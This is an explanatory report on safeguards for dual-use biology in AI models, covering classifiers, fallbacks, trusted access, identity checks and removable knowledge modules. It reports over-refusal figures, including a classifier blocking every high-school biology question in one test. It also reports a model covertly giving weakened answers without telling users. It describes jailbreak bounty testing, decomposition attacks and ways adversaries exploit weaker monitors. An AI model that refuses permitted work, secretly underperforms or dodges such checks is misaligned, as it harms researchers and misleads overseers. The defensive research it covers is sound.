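# User identity, purpose and deployment context in AI safeguards for dual-use science

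## What makes a scientific request dual-use, and what a safeguard can know about it

A request is dual-use if its answer could serve both legitimate research and serious harm. In biology, the two uses often share the same laboratory steps. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives two examples in its announcement *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that crash blood pressure in humans. A pharmaceutical laboratory and someone planning an attack could ask about either step in the same words.

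Companies that offer AI models to the public use safeguards (training, filters and reviews) to keep the models from helping with serious harm. People who work on these safeguards disagree about how much context a safeguard should consider beyond the request itself. Context here means who the user is, what the work is for, what the user did earlier, and which product or institution the request comes through.

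Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, illustrates the problem with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer wants to know so that a vaccine can train the immune system on those features, while an attacker might want to know in order to change them. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, gives a similar example of maps showing how a pathogen is likely to evolve, which help public health agencies prepare but could also reveal blind spots in human immunity.

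Most biology questions are clearly not dual-use, and those that are differ in how much an answer would add to what the user could find elsewhere. *Navigating Dual-Use*, an essay by the security company Irregular on a similar problem in cybersecurity, proposes using technical complexity as a guide. Undergraduate-level material is easy to find, so withholding it prevents little. Expert-level material is harder to find elsewhere, and the smaller group of people who need it mostly work for known organisations. Irregular thinks this reasoning probably applies to biology too.

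A good purpose doesn't make an answer safe, either. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, draws attention to hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories that handle dangerous materials outside the usual safety protocols. They can cause an accident without meaning any harm. Even if a safeguard could identify every user's intentions, it would still have to assess whether the user could do the work safely.

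### One request, step by step

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). If someone asks such a model the antibody question, the developer can inspect the exchange at several points and has different information at each.

The oldest safeguard is training the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, which OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes as the company's historical practice. According to an issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, this involves fine-tuning a model on curated examples, including refusals, and rewarding answers that human raters prefer. When the model receives the antibody question, it can use the text of the conversation, which includes the question, anything the user wrote before it, and usually a system prompt, the standing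 instructions that whoever runs the product places before the chat.

These surroundings affect what the model does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's consumer app, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, a less capable Claude model. That finding comes from a general audit of behaviour and doesn't give a rate for biology, but it suggests that the model may answer differently if our user adds "I work on vaccines", a claim the model can't check.

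The next component is a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and decides whether a safeguard should act. Anthropic's Fable models, the versions on general release, have one for biology. An input classifier typically estimates the probability that the text contains restricted material. It works from much the same text as the model does, and Wybitul notes that current classifiers' inferences about the user come mostly from what the user typed. Developers could connect classifiers to outside information. Without it, a classifier is weak against a plan that someone has spread over several accounts or split into innocent-looking pieces, which could include the antibody question. The Frontier Model Forum also lists this limitation.

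An output classifier examines what the model has begun to write. This provides evidence that the request alone does not, because a loosely worded question can lead to a detailed protocol and an alarming one may lead only to textbook immunology. But the output adds no evidence about who will read it. Because output classifiers must work quickly, developers sometimes make them less capable than the model they monitor, and an adversary can exploit that difference.

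Based on the result, the system can then answer, refuse, or use a fallback, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model. With Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, most biology research tasks still trigger a fallback to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Irregular lists milder options: allow the request but monitor it, or allow it once the user passes some verification.

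Here a safeguard can also use the status of the account, a fact from outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users a more capable model or looser safeguards. So the antibody question, word for word, can be treated differently depending on a decision made about the account weeks earlier.

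Account-level review comes last, sometimes long after the model has answered. NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, recounts in *Risky Business* that OpenAI worked through how someone might misuse its models in biology and concluded that making a weapon would take weeks or months of sustained interaction. The company therefore focused on detecting prolonged patterns of malicious use instead of trying to block every worrying question. Human or automated reviewers can see sequences of requests that a single-request filter misses. The antibody question looks ordinary amid a long run of work on one vaccine candidate, but less so after repeated attempts to get around a filter.

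This review is possible only if someone keeps the records. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring as the default. Some customers instead have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing and has no history to search. Anthropic is introducing a system that runs the monitoring on records in the customer's own infrastructure. Under that system, the customer is responsible by default for any human review, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

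### Four kinds of context

Contextual information about a request falls into four kinds: identity, stated purpose, past conduct and deployment setting. Its reliability depends heavily on its source. Context is asserted when users describe themselves or their purpose without proof, and verified when the provider or a third party has checked their identity, affiliation or purpose.

Identity is the easiest to verify. Wybitul puts the one-time cost of a commercial identity check or an institutional login at under two dollars per user. Such a check creates a trail for investigators and may deter some people, but it gives little information about what a person will do with an answer. An institutional affiliation or a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens is more informative, and fewer people can produce one.

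Purpose is the most important context for a dual-use request and the hardest to check, because anyone can type a good reason. Irregular gives the example of a user who presents a harmful cybersecurity request as a test of their own system. To verify a purpose, a provider needs somebody who knows the work, which is why Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, want research institutions to vouch for users of biological AI tools. Even then, the institution vouches for a person or a project and can't see how the person will use each answer.

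A provider can observe an account's past conduct directly, without relying on the user's word. A new account that immediately requests advanced attack techniques is more concerning than one with years of defensive work. But the record is tied to an account rather than a person, so a doctoral student who signed up yesterday has no more history than an attacker who did the same.

Deployment setting means the product or institution through which the request comes. In a consumer app, the provider may have little information about the user beyond the account itself. In a product that another company has built on the API, the user is that company's customer, and the model's developer may never have dealt with them. In an institution's workspace, an employer decides who gets an account and can take responsibility for its staff. Providers already treat these settings differently. Under Anthropic's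 *Real-time cyber safeguards*, API and enterprise organisations can apply for any tier of access for security work, while individual and team plans qualify for a tier named Defense Access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before it admits them. Reviewing those controls helps address accidents as well as malice, which checking identity alone would not do.

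### Two kinds of error, and a base rate

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard flags, such as a vaccine researcher's question that goes unanswered. A false negative is a request that it should have flagged but did not, such as an attacker's question that gets answered. Irregular regards both as unavoidable in practice, because a stricter policy produces more false positives and a looser one produces more false negatives. Better information is one of the few things that can reduce both.

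Developers define "false positive" narrowly in their documents, so their figures need careful reading. Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier fires on content outside the scope that the company set for it, and that scope includes professional virology. When the Fable classifier flags a virologist's legitimate question, it is therefore working as designed, even though a harmless request has failed. As a result, a company can report a large fall in false positives while professional researchers see no change.

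The base rate is the share of a group's requests that are malicious. If almost nobody in the group means harm, most of the requests that even a good classifier flags will come from innocent people, because there are so many more of them. The base rate also depends on how one defines the group. It probably differs between the users of a free app and the staff of a vaccine institute, and that difference is a large part of the case for using context.

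### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that the capabilities behind scientific progress could also help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats, and it expected its upcoming models to reach the "high" level on its scale of biological capability (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*). A year later Anthropic launched Fable 5 and blocked almost all biology queries. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that the model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", by which it meant capabilities the actor could not find anywhere else.

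In its September system card, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and deploying a known chemical or biological weapon. The company calls this judgement conservative and does not claim certainty. It judges that the model falls short of the next threshold, at which it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. On a test of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Biologists who sought dangerous help from a version without the usual safeguards gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Reviewers also found scaling errors of an order of magnitude and guessed dose figures, and users who knew how to challenge the model caught such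 errors more often. If that holds generally, the people who get the most out of these models are trained scientists, whose credentials would pass a check.

The size of the danger is still disputed. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outside evaluators access for other kinds of risk. An analysis by SecureBio and the think tank RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that language models frequently gave novices incorrect advice in a 2025 laboratory study, but those models are now old. Nobody can settle the question by experiment, because the decisive test would be to watch someone build a weapon. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman tells the Financial Times that scientists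 have reached no consensus on the level of risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all now vet users for advanced capabilities and monitor accounts, according to the same article, but nobody has yet established how much this use of context helps.

There are four competing positions on what safeguards should do. One is that a safeguard should judge the request alone, because a user can invent everything else. Another is that providers should verify who is asking and open sensitive material to those who pass. A third is that safeguards should infer purpose from the conversation, the account's activity and the deployment setting, without requiring credentials from every user. The fourth is that the main controls should be outside the AI model, for instance at the companies that synthesise DNA, because an attacker with a good answer still has to obtain the materials.

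## The case for judging the request alone

Under the first of these positions, a safeguard's response depends only on the content of the exchange, not on who sent it. A virologist, a student and an attacker who type the antibody question all get the same response. Users don't have to submit a passport or an employer's letter, so the provider doesn't build up a register of people who ask about pathogens. Claiming to develop vaccines doesn't help a user, because the rule makes no exception for vaccine developers. New users can start work as soon as they open an account, and the provider's cost of checking each user doesn't rise as more people join.

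The point about lying matters most in biology. Anthropic warned in its August announcement that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A safeguard that is more permissive when users state a legitimate purpose therefore helps whoever is most willing to invent one. Judging content avoids this problem, but a classifier that reads the conversation also reads any claims in it, so it has to be trained to disregard them.

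Anthropic also wanted to release its model quickly. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its new biology classifier was still very broad, but the company estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Blocking nearly all of biology for everyone let people in other fields use the model in the meantime. Whether judging the request alone can work in the longer run depends on how precisely a classifier can separate restricted content from the harmless material around it.

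### How a written rule becomes a classifier

Anthropic's method starts from a classifier constitution, a set of written rules on allowed and restricted content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. Its chemical weapons example allows explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but restricts content on acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. These rules concern subject matter, not users. The allowed list needs as much care as the restricted one, because a classifier that has seen few examples of harmless chemistry tends to block chemistry in general.

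The researchers then need examples of both kinds. They take a language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests and prompt it to write questions across all the categories, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out any refusals. The researchers translate and rephrase the examples to get more of them, so that the classifier learns to recognise the content in many wordings, and they also have a model generate attempts at evasion. Finally, they add a pool of ordinary harmless text. Sharma and colleagues got that pool from contractors rather than from users' conversations, which fits the aim of collecting as little as possible about users.

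The team uses this material to train two language models, one to classify inputs and the other to classify outputs. Classifying outputs is harder because the answer is still unfinished. Each training example is labeled harmful or harmless as a whole, and the output classifier learns to predict that label from every partial version of the text. If the predicted probability of harm passes a threshold at any point, the system cuts the answer off.

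Someone has to choose the thresholds, and Sharma and colleagues did so by trying many combinations for the two classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most evasion attempts within fixed limits on false alarms. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, they allowed the system to wrongly refuse up to 5% of single questions, and up to half a percentage point more of the longer conversations than the unguarded model did. Those limits are a policy decision, because testing can measure the false refusals and missed attacks at each setting but can't determine how many refused students are worth one blocked attacker.

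In adversarial testing, Sharma and colleagues looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, meaning ways of prompting that get past the safeguards on the great majority of questions in a field. They focused on these because a novice trying to make a weapon needs detailed and correct answers to a long series of questions, and can't tell a bad answer from a good one. If the process has ten independent steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each, which is roughly what the most successful tester achieved, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. So a filter that fails quite often can still stop most novices. The researchers call their model illustrative, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. The argument is also much weaker for an expert who is missing only one or two steps.

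### Refusals, cost and robustness

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the first prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody submitted a method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But it refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, which made it unusable.

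A revised version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much closer to deployable. It blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, while the model's own refusal training blocked 14%. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. When the team applied the improved method to the wider constitution, which also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, which suggests that much of a refusal rate depends on how much the rule covers. The researchers also found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty programme for the first generation produced one universal jailbreak.

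In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in stages. They first replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer together with the question that led to it. This made the system harder to fool but increased the compute it needed by 50%. They then added a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. Because the first classifier only refers exchanges to the second, it can raise many false alarms without itself refusing anyone.

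In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe averages its scores over a run of neighbouring words or word fragments, so a single alarming term is unlikely to trigger it. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. That stage combines the probe's score, weighted at 0.55, with a larger classifier's score, weighted at 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

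| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

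The fall in cost is the clearest gain. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model, which makes it practical to check every exchange for every user. The robustness results are also good, but the counts are so small that the ranking of the three newer designs could be due to chance. Testers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

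The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, but that compares it with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which used a different classifier, constitution and sample of traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the earlier design, its rate was 0.073%, so the drop to 0.050% is about a third. The new rate is also an average that includes people asking for recipes and help with spreadsheets, so it is a poor guide to how often biologists are refused. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

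### Claude Fable 5

Those refusal rates belong to classifiers that narrowly target information about weapons. Anthropic runs such classifiers on all its recent frontier models. For Fable 5, it added a second, much broader classifier, which blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

Some of the reasoning came from an exercise with a peaceful purpose, described in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant pathologists and three general microbiologists, were each paired with someone skilled in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Although the exercise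 was small, Anthropic regarded it as the strongest single sign that the model might replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. The company concluded that the model fell short of that threshold but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. A narrow list of weapons questions offers little protection against that kind of help, since nothing in the exercise would have been on it.

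Anthropic sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, safety margin and clearly benign. The classifier should block the first three. The safety margin is content that is very probably harmless but that the classifier blocks on purpose because it is close to restricted content. At launch, the margin included most of biology. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, more than 95% of sessions were unaffected by any of the new classifiers, but that could be because few sessions involve biology. The effect depends heavily on the type of work. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, 20.9% of the attempts hit a safety block.

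The anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test, shows how the launch policy affected biology. It tested the model on 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. Fable 5 blocked 43 (36%), while Opus 4.8, the control, answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 (100%) |
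| Virology | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long the body takes to restore phosphocreatine, an energy store in muscle, after hard exercise.

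The classifier blocked only four more high-school biology questions than virology questions. If it really blocked both subjects at the same rate, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The tester also used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random selection, and tested one configuration at one time. The write-up is undated, but its use of Opus 4.8 as the control suggests that the test preceded the August revision. The test shows that the classifier at that time responded to biology as a topic and barely distinguished a school exam from research, which fits Anthropic's own account of blocking nearly everything.

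Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the launch settings "a little too trigger-happy". The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* describes harmless requests that stopped sessions mid-task. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. This matters for safety as well as sales, because frustrated users may move to a model with weaker safeguards.

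### The August revision

Over several weeks in the summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out the harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, made new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. The new version went live on Anthropic's own platforms on 6 August, with cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock to follow. In Anthropic's testing, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks across the company's products by about 85%.

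This is evidence for judging content, because Anthropic didn't need to learn anything about its users to let through most of what it had been blocking. People can now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help with a biology course, and healthcare professionals get more help with clinical work. The steps that produced the classifier (rules, examples, training, checks) could also repair it within weeks.

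However, the figure comes from Anthropic alone, and it counts fallbacks avoided but doesn't measure how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, without publishing a rate.

The average also doesn't show what happened to specialists. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

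### What the user sees after a block

Falling back to another model makes a broad rule less burdensome than refusing outright, because the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. The replacement depends on the subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, biology requests go to Opus 5 and requests about offensive hacking techniques go to the older Opus 4.8. Opus has its own safeguards, though, and may also block the request.

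In Anthropic's apps, the switch to Opus is automatic by default. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. The original question is still in the conversation at that point and may trigger the classifier again. Users who turn off automatic switching get a pause instead and can edit their message. Companies that build on the API have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request returns only a reason for the block.

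The classifier checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a passage in an attached paper can trigger a block that the user's own words would not. Judging "the request alone" therefore means judging all of this text, not just the user's last message, without considering who the user is.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weakened answers to requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as infrastructure for training large models, without telling users. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of its 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to a personal wiki page, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, the methods listed in the original system card included changes to the prompt and to the model's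 internal workings.

One argument for secrecy is that a visible block shows an attacker that a particular wording failed, so the attacker can try another. Sharma and colleagues told their testers which answers had passed and let them try again, which they considered more help than a real attacker would normally have. Anthropic said it was concerned that, without enforcement, the people most willing to break its terms would benefit most.

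The objections were stronger, and came from AI safety experts as well as the company's usual critics. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described the policy as "secret sabotage" and thought it supported the claim that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Within about a day Anthropic apologised, saying "we made the wrong tradeoff", and made the safeguard visible. The revised system card of 11 June describes an ordinary fallback to an Opus model for these requests.

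A single rule for all users is easier to accept if they can see when it applies. Anthropic never applied the hidden method to biology, where it would have done more damage. Researchers who unknowingly receive a weakened protocol may waste weeks on it, or follow it in a laboratory where mistakes are dangerous. If they know that Opus wrote the answer, they can check it, look elsewhere or complain. Secrecy would also have hidden the errors that led to the August revision, because people can't report a block they don't know about. Anthropic asks for such reports to help it narrow the classifiers.

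Attackers can still learn from visible blocks by trial and error, and Anthropic addresses this partly by charging users for requests that its biology classifier stops before the model has written anything. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, and that biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. But it does not count a blocked virologist as a false positive, so legitimate specialists can be charged for requests that are refused.

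### Requests that the text cannot sort

The main objection to judging the request alone is that better classifiers can correct only one of two problems. They can shrink the safety margin, because the harmless requests in it differ from restricted ones in ways a well-trained classifier can learn. Cunningham and colleagues suggest further training on examples made to teach the intended boundary, so the margin will probably get smaller still. But if a vaccine designer and an attacker send the same words and the same files, any rule that considers only the request must answer both or refuse both, however large the classifier or its training set.

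A problem in training the probe shows why. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless words before one turns dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues point out that ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% for the shared opening, since the identical words carry both labels. They solved this by changing the training so that the probe can score the opening as harmless until the dangerous part appears. With a truly dual-use request, a dangerous part may never appear, because the two users diverge after the conversation has ended, in what they do with the answer.

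Defenders of this position can accept all this and still hold that the safeguard should block such requests for everyone. A researcher blocked by mistake is left with Opus instead of Fable, while a mistaken answer could, in the worst case, contribute to a catastrophe. If the provider can't reliably tell the two users apart, they argue, treating them alike is the honest policy, and trying to distinguish them would mostly reward good liars. This argument is reasonable if the block lasts a few weeks or covers a small set of questions. It gets weaker as the gap between the two models grows and as the block extends to most of the daily work of virologists and drug designers, because the whole burden falls on the people with the best reasons to ask. Anthropic doesn't defend blocking everyone as a permanent arrangement. It keeps the text-based rule for the general public and has committed to giving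 researchers access by another route, which requires knowing who they are.

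## The case for verifying who is asking

Wybitul proposes that providers check who their users are before answering sensitive questions. Providers would sort sensitive answers into risk categories and release each category only to users whose verified credentials match it.

Wybitul argues that filters that judge only content block legitimate researchers but let through attackers who split a harmful question into innocent-looking pieces, which Wybitul calls a decomposition attack. A model that refuses to explain how to modify a virus to evade the immune system might still answer the antibody question and others like it. Making the model harder to jailbreak doesn't stop such an attack, since no single question breaks a rule. Deleting the knowledge from the model would stop it, but the vaccine designer would lose access too.

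*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) had already called "know your customer" (KYC) checks "particularly promising". In these checks, a provider establishes that a customer is legitimate before serving them. Wybitul ties the check to the content of each answer, so most users never encounter it. In cybersecurity, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) described a similar capability, which would detect dual-use requests as they arrive and answer them only for authorised users, but noted that it still needed research.

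### Matching answers to credentials

The provider first draws up the categories with experts in the field. Existing schemes such as laboratory biosafety levels mostly classify whole organisms or compounds, which is too coarse for controlling knowledge. The experts would therefore divide each topic into parts. For a dangerous pathogen, the parts might be how to obtain it, grow it, purify it and operate the specialised equipment. The experts would estimate how often each part serves harmless and harmful ends, and assign it a risk level. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a sign that this can work, because it lists precursors as well as the controlled compounds.

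Next, the provider attaches a check to each category. In Wybitul's example for pathogen biology, basic knowledge requires no check, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require proof of identity, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certification. When the model writes an answer, the system classifies it, looks up the user's credentials and releases the answer only if those credentials cover its category.

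Suppose an anonymous user asks for a protocol for growing a dangerous virus in cell culture, and the experts have placed such protocols in the high-risk category. The model begins to write, but the system recognises the category, finds no credentials and stops the answer. A message tells the user which certification would unlock it. Rewording the question helps only if it also makes the classifier miss the category.

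A student who has shown an identity document can get the CRISPR protocol but not this one. The student is refused just as the anonymous user is, except that the provider now has a name to go with the request. A virologist with the certification gets the full protocol without having to explain what she wants it for, and the basic scheme wouldn't check her explanation if she gave one.

If the classifier has low confidence, the system might let the model finish the answer while keeping fuller records, and have the answer reviewed before the user sees it. But if the classifier misclassifies the protocol as basic knowledge with high confidence, all three users receive it, so the scheme still depends on the kind of classifier described in the previous section.

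Wybitul argues that legitimate users lose nothing if a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, because anyone who dislikes the check can accept the refusal they would have had anyway. Wybitul argues that safety doesn't suffer either if the checks are strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries, but the paper has no data on how strict they would need to be.

Preventing decomposition attacks is more disruptive, because the provider has to verify users before giving answers that it now gives to anyone. Wybitul estimates the worst case by considering a crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens. A keyword search through the topics of a million conversations on the free and Pro plans of claude.ai suggests that this system would affect 0.85% of them, a share that Wybitul expects providers to find acceptable. Like Anthropic's refusal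 rates, this figure is an average over all users, and the system could affect most of a microbiologist's work conversations.

### Modules that a provider can switch off

Wybitul also proposes classifying answers without relying on an outside classifier that is weaker than the model it checks. The proposal uses one model with small expert modules, each holding the knowledge of one sensitive category. Training a separate model for each level of access would also avoid the outside classifier, but a provider might need dozens of them.

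To build a model with a separate virology module, developers would first remove the sensitive knowledge from an existing model and then train a new model to imitate the result. They would train it with gradient routing, so that virology examples change only the virology module. The new model would learn to activate the module only when writing about virology. A simple external check could detect the activation and look up the user's authorisation. Classification would add little delay because the modules are small. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid detection would lose access to the knowledge inside it.

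This was entirely theoretical in 2025, but researchers have since tested part of it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports training a model on Wikipedia so that its biology knowledge collected in removable parameters. For the same loss of biology knowledge, removing those parameters reduced the model's other knowledge less than leaving biology articles out of the training data did.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested the idea on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each domain to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology papers, it predicts the text using both its general parameters and the virology module. Training always updates the module, but in the main experiment it updated the general parameters only half the time. The provider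 can later delete the module or leave it in place for trusted users. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of general text and roughly 40 million tokens per domain. Deleting a domain's module removed the capability about as well as never training on that domain. The researchers then tried to restore the capability by further training on about half a million tokens from the domain, and GRAM resisted this about as well as leaving the data out. A method that suppresses knowledge after training lost most of its effect under the same attack. GRAM also performed about as well as data filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

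Roland and colleagues also tested what happens when half the training data have no topic labels, which matters because nobody can label a frontier model's training data perfectly. They scored each model's skill at predicting text in a domain by the fraction of training an ordinary model needed to match it, so 1 means no loss. On domains the model was supposed to lack, GRAM scored 0.60 and data filtering 0.85. A score of 0.60 still leaves a good deal of skill, but some of it is general knowledge of language, which helps in predicting any text.

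These results support Wybitul's claim that developers can separate the knowledge. They don't test the claim that a module's activation could reveal what a request is about, because in GRAM the provider decides which modules are on. A provider using GRAM would give the anonymous user and the student a model without the virology module, and wouldn't need to classify their question. The virologist would get the whole module, including anything in it that no vaccine project needs, so the provider would still need other safeguards for her account.

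It's also unclear whether the method would work in a commercial product. Roland and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not whether they give useful laboratory advice. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, or whether virology can be cleanly separated from the rest of biology. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not applied GRAM to any production model and isn't sure it ever will. A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from papers a user supplies. In a discussion of a post by Roland and colleagues, one reply to this objection was that a developer could monitor the supplied material.

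### Matching controls to a tool

A provider can also decide who may use a tool, instead of checking each answer. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, proposes this for AI tools trained on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins and genomes.

The risk level of a tool depends on how much it could help someone design a harmful agent. Carter and Butchello suggest a higher level if the tool uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. The checks also depend on how users access the tool. Someone who downloads a complete model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. The framework allows looser checks for access through an API because the developer can monitor use and refuse requests.

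| Risk level and example from Carter and Butchello | Who may download the model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low: predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low: a general protein or genome model without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium: designs gene-therapy viruses that evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
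| 4, high: learned from high-risk pathogen genomes, with new laboratory data on variants | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user must pass an automated email or phone check and show an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. Establishing a reason requires an identity document or a call, plus evidence, such as publications, that the user belongs to the scientific community. To verify a specific project, the developer reviews grant papers or contacts someone at the institution who knows the plans. At this highest level, the developer checks the purpose of the work, which a biosafety certificate alone doesn't show.

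Carter and Butchello borrowed much of this from companies that synthesise DNA, which already screen their customers. For orders that resemble a pathogen or toxin, those companies often also ask for a signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. The framework is based on case studies, interviews and a workshop, and nobody has yet established the best way to assign a tool to a level.

Some of this approach now exists as software. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a program that screens a genetic design and combines the verdict with the user's access tier to give a fixed decision. If the verdict is to refuse, the program refuses users at every tier. Writing such a rule is easier than deciding which verdict each design should get.

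### Dividing the work between institutions and hosts

Feldman and colleagues base their KYC proposal for protein design tools on the limits of screening outputs. Comparing a new protein with known pathogens catches copies and close relatives but misses novel designs, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether a protein is dangerous. So they want the host, meaning whoever runs the model, to consider both what the output resembles and whether it can trust the user.

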